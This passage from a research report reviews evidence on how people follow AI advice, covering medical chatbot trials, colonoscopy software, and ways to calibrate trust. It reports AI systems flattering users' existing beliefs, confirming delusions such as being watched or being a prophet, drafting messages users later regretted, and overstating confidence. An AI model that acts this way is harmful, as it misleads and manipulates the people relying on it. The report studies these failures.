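Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In one, members of the public ask their advisers about the risks and reach similar conclusions. Each person also knows that everyone else can get equally good advice, so people who had kept their doubts to themselves discover that they are in a large majority. Their combined opposition stops the race. In the other, governments consult advisers about their rivals. A government that misreads a rival's intentions may attack out of fear, but good advice would show all the governments their situation and which agreements they could verify.

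Timing could also matter, because people on both sides of a dispute may agree to rely on a method as long as neither side knows which of them it will favour. Once they have seen its answers, the losing side has a reason to call it unreliable. Relatedly, Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy, including his own, because they would lose the trust that makes them useful.

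He lists several objections himself. Advisers might flatter each user's existing beliefs, and their developers have a commercial reason to play down the dangers of AI. Many groups will claim that their AI is truthful, and the public may be unable to tell which claims are true. People might gradually hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Building trustworthy advisers might take longer than building merely powerful ones. The evidence on sycophancy suggests that no AI adviser yet has the reliable methods he requires, at least for personal disputes.

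Shared methods would make it possible for AI advisers to agree, but would also make their agreement weaker evidence of the truth. If 1,000 advisers reason independently and nearly all of them warn of a danger, that is a strong reason to believe in it, but if they all run on the same model or learned from the same material, their warnings may amount to little more than one opinion. People would need some check outside the advisers to know whether the agreement was sound.

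Such a check exists for some questions. Forethought points out that forecasts are fairly easy to test by waiting to see what happens, so a forecasting tool can earn trust through its record. It worries about questions without a clear answer to test against, such as which digital minds are conscious. If a developer trains an AI to give answers that people find helpful on such questions, the AI may become persuasive but wrong, and nobody might notice. Whether to halt the development of more powerful AI depends partly on forecasts and partly on values, so a good forecasting record would justify only some of the trust that Goldhaber's plan needs.

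### Human intermediaries who contest one another

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues for relying on many human intermediaries instead. Scientists can trust one another's results because they can assess the data and methods. Most citizens can't assess these, so they depend on journalists, podcasters, campaign groups and others to tell them which findings to believe. These intermediaries know what a particular audience believes and what it has to lose. A community that public institutions have treated badly may have good reasons to doubt an official statement about a vaccine, and someone who knows those reasons can respond to them.

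The paper mainly criticizes AI that identifies and suppresses misinformation, and argues that its designers face a circular problem. They can't know that the AI has picked out real misinformation unless they know its method is reliable, and they can't know its method is reliable unless they know that what it picked out really was misinformation. Following expert consensus doesn't fully solve this, because experts agree most on questions that are easy to answer, and someone still has to decide which consensus to follow. The paper argues that it is better to let intermediaries challenge one another in public and to treat AI as one more participant open to challenge.

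An assistant that gives advice when asked harms this process less than one that removes what people have written, so the argument only partly applies to it. The argument still applies when people ask a chatbot to settle a dispute between a newspaper and a campaign group and consult nothing else.

The paper also concedes that dishonest intermediaries can win an audience's trust by the same means as honest ones, which it calls the "symmetry problem". It argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one would be worse. Its claim that public argument tends to expose the dishonest ones relies mostly on plausibility, with little evidence of how often this happens. It concludes only that human intermediaries are not obviously worse than AI and may be better.

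Public argument among intermediaries can catch an AI's mistakes only if some of them got their information elsewhere. If a journalist, a campaigner who criticises her and a doctor who reads them both have all asked the same chatbot, they may all accept the same mistake and so never argue about it.

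## What happens to people who follow AI advice

Most of the experiments described so far ended as soon as participants had given their answers. To find out how advice affects people afterwards, researchers have to contact them again later.

### Talking to a chatbot about a personal problem

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with 2,302 participants who broadly matched the UK's adult population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Participants picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about a problem they had in that area. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss the problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and a control group of about one in nine to discuss a hobby or interest with it instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and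 reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies. The hobby chatbot gave about four pieces of advice for every ten messages it wrote, although nobody had told it to give any.

About six in ten people in the control group said they followed a chatbot's tips about a hobby, so much of the headline 75.6% may reflect how easy chatbot advice is to follow, or how readily people say yes to the question. Only the difference of 16 percentage points (reported in the paper as a 27% increase) can be attributed to having discussed a personal problem. That difference doesn't measure the chatbot's whole influence, because the hobby tips may also have changed what people did. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison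 group with the same problems and no chatbot, to see how many took the same steps anyway.

The figures also have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, and they include people who had already planned to do what the chatbot recommended. Someone who got six suggestions and tried only the easiest could presumably say they had followed the advice. Participants had rated their intention to follow the advice right after the conversation, so some may have later said they followed it in order to seem consistent.

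GPT-4o received demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem for half of the people who discussed one. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight points. The effect is small, but an assistant that remembers months of conversation would have far more information about its user. Instructing GPT-4o to give more concrete advice or to emphasize safety more made no clear difference.

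People followed health advice (73.0%) more often than career advice (64.8%), perhaps because going for a walk is easier than changing jobs. Both figures, and the 70.5% for relationship advice, are below the overall 75.6%, so they must have a different base.

Among people who rated their problem's severity as very high, 62% followed the advice. This was the lowest rate for any level of severity, and the highest was for problems in the middle. More than 60% of people also followed high-stakes advice, such as advice to make a major career move. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely on AI less when more depends on it, which is only partly right given the lower rate for the most severe problems. Following AI advice on serious matters is also worrying only if the advice is bad. Someone with a serious problem has more reason to follow good advice than someone with a trivial one,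 and the trial did not measure whether each person's advice was right for them.

Participants were unlikely to see clearly harmful advice, because a second AI model screened every message and had GPT-4o replace the ones it flagged. After reviewing the flagged messages, the researchers judged 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote to be potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 people, or about 1% of the sample, would have seen at least one such message. These figures depend on what counts as harmful, and the professionals whose ratings trained the screening model often disagreed about that.

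The researchers combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, anxiety and sleep into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers call it a temporary reduction in well-being in the abstract, but in the discussion section they also say that talking about hobbies gave people a temporary lift. The difference may therefore be due as much to the control group feeling better as to the others feeling worse.

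People with the personalised chatbot had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than people with the ordinary one, but no higher than the control group. Those who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, and this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better for other reasons.

An average can hide a few people who got much worse, so the researchers also looked for individuals whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had increased markedly or crossed a clinical threshold. About 6% to 8% of participants had deteriorated in this way, with similar rates in every group. Because every group talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether using one helps or harms people.

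Luettgau and colleagues studied one conversation with one model in one country, and they told all participants to treat the advice with caution. Someone who asks a chatbot about her marriage every night for a year might fare differently. Well-being is also an incomplete measure of whether advice was good. If someone follows advice to see a doctor about a cough and the doctor catches an infection early, she may be healthier for it but no happier three weeks later.

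### Medical decisions

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help people assess medical problems correctly. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of its kind. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right answers in advance. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, tried to work out what was wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly Google.

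The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing a course of action. Most of the chatbots' knowledge of conditions did not reach users, whose accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower than the chatbots' own. The gap for the course of action was only about 12 points, because the chatbots were not very good at this themselves. Someone who had typed in the whole scenario and followed the model's advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong course of action 44% of the time.

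About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where they were and how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion when the right answer was gallstones. The estimate of one half is rough if it comes from the 30 or so conversations that Newsmax says the team studied closely.

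Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people reported the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who described the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who described a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked more about the headache before recommending either. Bean argues that chatbots should do the same, since patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter.

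The models often mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, and users had trouble telling them apart. They also invented a few suggestions, such as an emergency number with too few digits.

The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A person with real stomach pain can say where it hurts without looking it up, but she may be too frightened to describe it clearly. The models are also out of date. OpenAI told the New York Times that it has retired the one in the trial, that newer ones make far fewer errors and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These are the company's own figures, but more follow-up questions should help with the problem Bean describes.

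### Tests of newer medical chatbots

Newer products still misjudge how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases, varied the details and collected 960 responses. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases where the patient's breathing was about to fail, it recommended getting checked within a day or two. Its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

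*CARE-Bench* (2026), which proposes a new test for medical chatbots, reports from the same research that the tool also made the opposite mistake, recommending too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. A needless trip to a clinic is usually much less harmful than a missed emergency, but it takes time and money, and enough of these trips would leave clinics with less time for other patients. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 KFF survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said that a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

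The researchers designed the cases to be difficult and no patients took part, so these error rates are not the ones ordinary users face. Users might do worse if they left out details, as in the Oxford study, or better if they ignored advice that seemed wrong.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a more recent study that did involve patients. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but if 3% of conversations were dangerous, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 98. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients made better decisions than they would have made without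 the chatbot.

Few studies measure what happens to people who follow AI advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. They relied mainly on what people said about chatbots and on researchers' checks of the chatbots' answers. Even the experiments on following advice or seeking care mostly measured what people intended to do.

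### Where AI advice has improved decisions

Professionals have gained more from AI advice. Clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* did much better with a customised GPT system than with conventional resources, and doctors in another study got better at diagnosing rare blood diseases after seeing a model's suggestions. In both studies the AI worked from a written case, so the results didn't depend on a patient knowing what to mention.

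Colonoscopy provides evidence from real patients. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and marks anything that looks suspicious. The software is more like older decision aids than a chatbot, because doctors don't talk to it or ask it for advice, but they still decide what to do about the areas it marks.

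*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a trial of 795 patients at four Danish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients when they used the AI software and in 46.6% when they didn't. The researchers did not assign patients strictly at random, so the two groups may have differed somewhat. The improvement was clear among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies but not among those with less experience.

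Finding more growths is valuable only if it prevents disease. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that trials have consistently found higher detection with AI, particularly of very small growths, but that nobody has followed patients for long enough to know whether fewer die of cancer. It also cites a 39% increase in removals of one type of polyp, though removing these polyps may do nothing to prevent cancer. The Danish trial found no significant increase in the removal of harmless tissue, so the number of unnecessary removals may depend on how doctors use the software.

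Lay people can also benefit from AI advice. In the index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot that promoted the better fund led more people to choose it. These participants had only two options and did not have to describe anything, whereas participants in the Oxford study had to work out what to say and how to interpret a reply that was partly wrong.

### Skill after the AI is gone

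Advice that improves today's decision could leave a person less able to make the next one alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known evidence, a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 points.

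The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The study was not randomized, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, once doctors had the software, they might have saved it for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in patients examined without it. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

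A newer study did not find a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
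|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | n/a | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their overall rate was still higher afterwards than at the start, but the doctors who found the fewest polyps did few colonoscopies in the last stage, which pushed the rate up. The difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, so the software apparently hadn't taught the doctors anything lasting. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage, which conflicts with the Danish trial, where experienced doctors gained the most.

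The Norwegian study makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a smaller one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about five points. A loss would also be hard to detect among the inexperienced doctors, who had on average 17 more months of experience with colonoscopies in the last stage than in the first. This extra practice could have made up for any skill they lost by using the software.

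There is slight evidence that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concludes that doctors who trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

Spotting polyps is a visual skill that these doctors practise hundreds of times a year. People decide whether to leave a marriage too rarely to develop skill at it in the same way, so the colonoscopy results are a poor guide to what people lose by asking a chatbot about their private lives. They might lose the habit of working out for themselves what they want.

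### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic. The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

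Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her values by pressuring her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really see it that way. Or it could distort her actions by writing a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

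Under this definition, deference and loss of skill are not disempowerment in themselves. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. A patient who follows her doctor's orders is disempowered only if those orders lead her to act against her own values.

Researchers can seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that the authorities were watching them, or told users they were prophets. The rates for values and actions were lower, but each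 was above one in 10,000.

Moderate cases were far more common. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with around 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development. However, the definition of "moderate" is broad. It includes regularly handing over significant decisions by asking "what should I do", and many people who do that are just looking for advice.

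Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. Out of 1.5 million conversations, they found about 720 (0.048%) in which people had acted on false beliefs and about 270 (0.018%) in which people regretted what they had done. Most of the people who had acted on false beliefs still believed what Claude had confirmed. Some of those with regrets had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me".

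They consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. But with events this rare, a few false alarms can also inflate the count. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human's, but confusing "moderate" with "severe" would still count as within one level.

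In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who had adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, while those who showed signs of distorted actions or values gave much lower ones, probably because many of them had regrets. Ratings can therefore help identify advice that users have come to regret, but not false beliefs they still hold.

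These ratings raise the possibility that training on approval encourages distortion, but they don't prove that people prefer it, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer, and found that choosing replies by its scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

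### Cases of serious harm

Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile cases in which people allege that conversations with chatbots contributed to severe distress, psychotic episodes or suicide. Such an allegation, even in a lawsuit, is unproven until a court has heard the other side and decided whether the chatbot's replies contributed to the harm. News reports written before then often depend on one party's account.

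A single complete chat log in which a chatbot encourages a person to harm himself proves that the product's safeguards can fail, and it may show how. It is much harder to tell from the log whether he would have come to harm anyway, since he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already in crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, so many people in danger must be talking to chatbots whether or not the chatbots make things worse.

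A single case also can't show how common such harm is. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, some will by coincidence have a breakdown soon after using it. Similarly, stories about chatbots sending people to hospital just in time show that the advice can help, but not how often it does, because people who were wrongly sent home, or who would have gone to hospital anyway, are less likely to tell their story.

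Trials have the opposite weakness, because they can miss rare harms. Suppose advice from a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000. That would be 100 people in every million users, but a trial with 2,302 people would have about a four in five chance of finding no cases. The UK trial was even less likely to detect such harm, because its researchers screened the messages and, for ethical and safety reasons, did not study people in crisis or people who use chatbots intensively.

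## What helps people rely on AI advice in the right cases

Many attempts to improve reliance on AI advice make people accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose someone receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right, and accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, she rejects two more wrong pieces of advice but also 18 more right ones. The gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. A change helps her do that only if it widens the gap.

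### Comparing the pair with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short on decision-making tasks, but showed more promise in creative work and did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI. The last result is possibly because someone who knows more than the AI about a subject is also better able to spot its mistakes.

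The advice may have helped people despite this result. The user in the earlier example of 100 decisions gained 15 right answers from it but still got fewer right than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the tools they cover are older than today's chatbots. The shortfall is smaller in some newer trials, but it has not become an advantage. The clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate*, for example, scored nearly as well as the AI alone. Better models also make it harder for a person working with AI to outperform the AI alone, because they leave fewer mistakes for the person to correct.

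### A mixed record

Raees and Papangelis also found that seven of the experiments they reviewed improved appropriate reliance, five reduced it and six had no clear effect. The successes included second opinions and designs that make people think before they accept an answer. Explanations that show similar examples or list the features of a case made no difference, nor did displaying the AI's uncertainty.

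Some of the negative results concern conditions that nobody introduced as remedies, such as the difficulty of the task. The count also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one, though a small experiment can easily miss a real benefit. The count is more useful as evidence that no remedy works everywhere than as a ranking of remedies.

### Explanations

Explanations often make an AI's answer more convincing whether or not it is right, even though they give people reasoning to check for mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving the combined results of person and AI. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw explanations corrected wrong advice no more often than people who didn't.

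An AI's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes between whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them do what they want to do. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting the computation, and it may then make people more confident in the answer than they should be. Raees and Papangelis add that a correct answer can come with a wrong explanation, so people who reject answers because of bad explanations will sometimes reject correct answers.

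For someone seeking advice, it probably matters more whether the stated reasons are true than whether they actually led the model to its recommendation. If a chatbot recommends a hotel because it has free cancellation, the user can look up the cancellation terms without knowing how the model works. If an explanation contains nothing the user can look up, they can judge it only by how fluent it is.

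### Making people think first

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them wait or write down their own answer first. These designs reduce over-reliance, but that could just mean people become less willing to follow the AI, even when it is right. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis gives some reason for concern, since people who answered first followed the AI about as often as they should have but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

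Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both kinds of error. Their participants, who all had at least an undergraduate degree, each answered 30 school science questions with two options. For each question, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, chose again, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was above 8, some participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. The wait reduced the two kinds of error combined and raised accuracy.

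A delay before the advice appeared did not help. When trust was below 5, some participants saw a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, and then saw its advice. They rejected good advice about as often as before. A pause may help only if people can already see the advice and think about it, but the two delays also came at different levels of trust, which could explain the different results.

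Zheng and colleagues mention a more direct approach, in which a chatbot asks people questions that make them reason about its answer. In the experiment they cite, this made people better at spotting flawed claims, rather than just more wary in general.

### Stated uncertainty

According to Zheng and colleagues, people rely less on a chatbot's answers when it expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not certain, but". This helps only if the chatbot expresses doubt mostly when it is wrong. If it hedged every answer equally, people's reliance on right and wrong answers would fall by the same proportion.

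Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment can be used to estimate how much accurate statements of confidence help. One version of their AI stated confidence levels between 50% and 95%, which matched how often it was right. Participants alone were right 67% of the time. Even someone unable to judge individual answers could follow the AI whenever its stated confidence was above 67% and otherwise keep her own answer. She would be right about 76% of the time, compared with about 73% if she always followed the AI.

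Another version of the AI overstated its confidence. When it claimed to be 95% confident, it was right only about 80% of the time. Using the same rule with this version, she would get about 69% of answers right, barely more than she would alone. A user can't tell from one answer whether an AI overstates its confidence, so its stated confidence is useful to her only if someone has checked it against how often the AI is right.

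### Links to sources

Providing sources has worked better than providing explanations. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot, while sources helped them reject its incorrect answers. Both made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which may not matter much if they would be asking the same chatbot.

A source helps only if people open it, and many don't. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people answers with two kinds of planted mistake. One was a recommendation that broke a requirement on the user's own list, which was on the screen. The other was a false claim that people could catch only by checking the source. Six people found the broken requirement and one found the false claim. Chatbots also have to supply the links, and they seldom did in the conversations that Biswas and Lin examined.

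### Disclosing how accurate the adviser is

An obvious way to correct misplaced trust is to tell people how often the AI is right. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Their experiment predates current models, but it separates good advisers from bad ones unusually clearly. They gave 545 people transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They earned a $3 bonus if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

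The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers picked the transcripts so that it was right about one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch. The table gives switches as a share of all transcripts, and the change in accuracy compared with participants' own first guesses:

| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score disclosed |
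|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

The changes of two points or less could be due to chance. People who didn't know the AI's score expected it to get about three in five right, however good it was, so they relied on all three advisers to a similar extent. Disclosing the score protected people from the worst adviser.

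Disclosing the AI's score did much less for people with the best adviser. They were right about 37% of the time alone and could have reached 60% by copying the AI every time, but they finished at 48% without the score and 46% with it. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure hardly matters when an AI is as good as people expect. Judging by their figures, people also need to know their own accuracy to use the AI's score well. Participants' average confidence in their first guesses was about 60%, far above their real accuracy, so an AI that was right 60% of the time must have looked no better than they were.

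A score of this kind helps people choose an adviser, but it doesn't help them decide which of that adviser's answers to trust. This score was also far more precise than any a real user could have, because it described the exact transcripts participants saw. The woman with the cough would need to know how often the chatbot is right about people who have her symptoms and describe them as she does. Its average accuracy over thousands of medical questions could be much higher or lower than that.

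### Questions before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users what they want before recommending anything. This should reduce omissions like those in the Oxford trial, but the questions can also change how people interpret the answer.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who each considered three of six everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a car. Each decision came with some firm requirements, and the chatbot either made a recommendation at once or first asked two questions about the person's preferences. Of the three recommendations each person received, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, a user choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week. The chatbot might ask whether she wanted to fit it herself, then recommend a lock that she could fit but that took two weeks to arrive.

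| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Gap | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by nearly the same amount. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the chatbot understood them better, but they did not report trusting it more.

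Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the chatbot asked no questions, it chose between the possible preferences at random, so people had more reason to want changes even when the answer met every requirement. Some people may also have rejected faulty answers for reasons unrelated to the fault. People named the planted mistake in 38% of faulty answers when the chatbot asked no questions and 30% when it did, a difference that could be chance. The evidence that questions made people read less carefully is therefore stronger than the evidence that questions made them miss more mistakes.

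People who had answered the chatbot's questions were less likely to name the mistake when it concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about (23%) than when it concerned a part the chatbot hadn't asked about (37%). Being asked about installation seems to have reassured them about everything related to it, including the delivery date.

At the end, the researchers pointed out each mistake and asked whether people had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the mistake, 90% where they said they had only suspected something was wrong, and 92% where they said they had noticed nothing. Such memories are unreliable, but if they are roughly right, a vague suspicion makes people hardly any less likely to accept a mistake. That may be why the small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment had so little effect.

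Chatbots may still be right to ask questions. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups, but in real use a well-chosen question should prevent some. Users benefit overall if the questions prevent more mistakes than the extra ones users miss by checking less carefully, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

### Declining to answer

Some developers train AI systems to withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong, which leaves users with fewer mistakes to catch. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied whether withholding some answers also changes how people treat the advice the AI does give.

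In one experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could revise each choice after seeing an AI's response. One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of them, and had been told beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often each group took it.

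The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the quarter who rated their financial skills highest, people changed their choice after 53% of the advice when the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% when it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the rate was 68% with silences and 73% without, which is not a significant difference. The accuracy of people's first choices made no difference to the effect.

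Occasional silence from the AI seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing patience with its advice. When their first choice was poor, the two groups of experts accepted advice at about the same rate early on (61% and 57%). Later, the rate was 67% among experts whose AI was sometimes silent and 41% among the others. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another, and the experts did report less of that effort when the AI was sometimes silent. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about two percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

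The AI's advice was always sound and the AI withheld it at random, so following more of it could do no harm. The experiment can't show whether the experts would also have accepted more bad advice. An AI that withholds advice when its confidence is low might lead people to assume that all the advice it gives is right, which would be reasonable only if its confidence reliably predicted whether its advice was correct.

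### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason propose that an AI should offer different help depending on how much the user trusts it at that moment. They first showed that users make different mistakes at different levels of trust. Doctors who diagnosed written cases with a simulated AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. The link between trust and mistakes may be stronger here than in most research because participants rated their trust after each case, just after learning whether the AI had been right.

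The researchers then showed participants reasons supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons it might be wrong when their trust was above 8. With the simulated AI, each measure reduced the error it targeted. Supporting explanations worked less well when everyone always saw them, and showing them this way lowered the doctors' accuracy.

A further test used a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, in a small version, with 30 people in each group answering science questions. The figures cover questions on which the person and the model first disagreed:

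| | Standard model | Model adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two error rates, when trust was low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answer correct, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

For someone who switched at random, the two error rates would add up to 100%. Their sum fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap between the rates of accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice grew from about 17 points to about 32. Of the results for the remedies described here, these come closest to showing that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

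The evidence is limited. The experiments had 20 to 30 people per group, so a few people with very low trust could account for many of the low-trust answers. The adapted behaviour may also have changed people's trust, and therefore which answers the researchers compared. Across all disagreements with the simulated AI, giving reasons against its answer led to smaller improvements. Participants who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the extra time may account for some of the improvement.

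Everyday use would be harder still, because the participants reported their trust after every question and always learned the right answer, which people who ask about their marriages do not. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, their methods were poor at detecting very high or very low trust. High trust also isn't always a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that if an AI is much more accurate than its user, giving the user reasons to doubt it could do more harm than good.

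### When checking is worth the trouble

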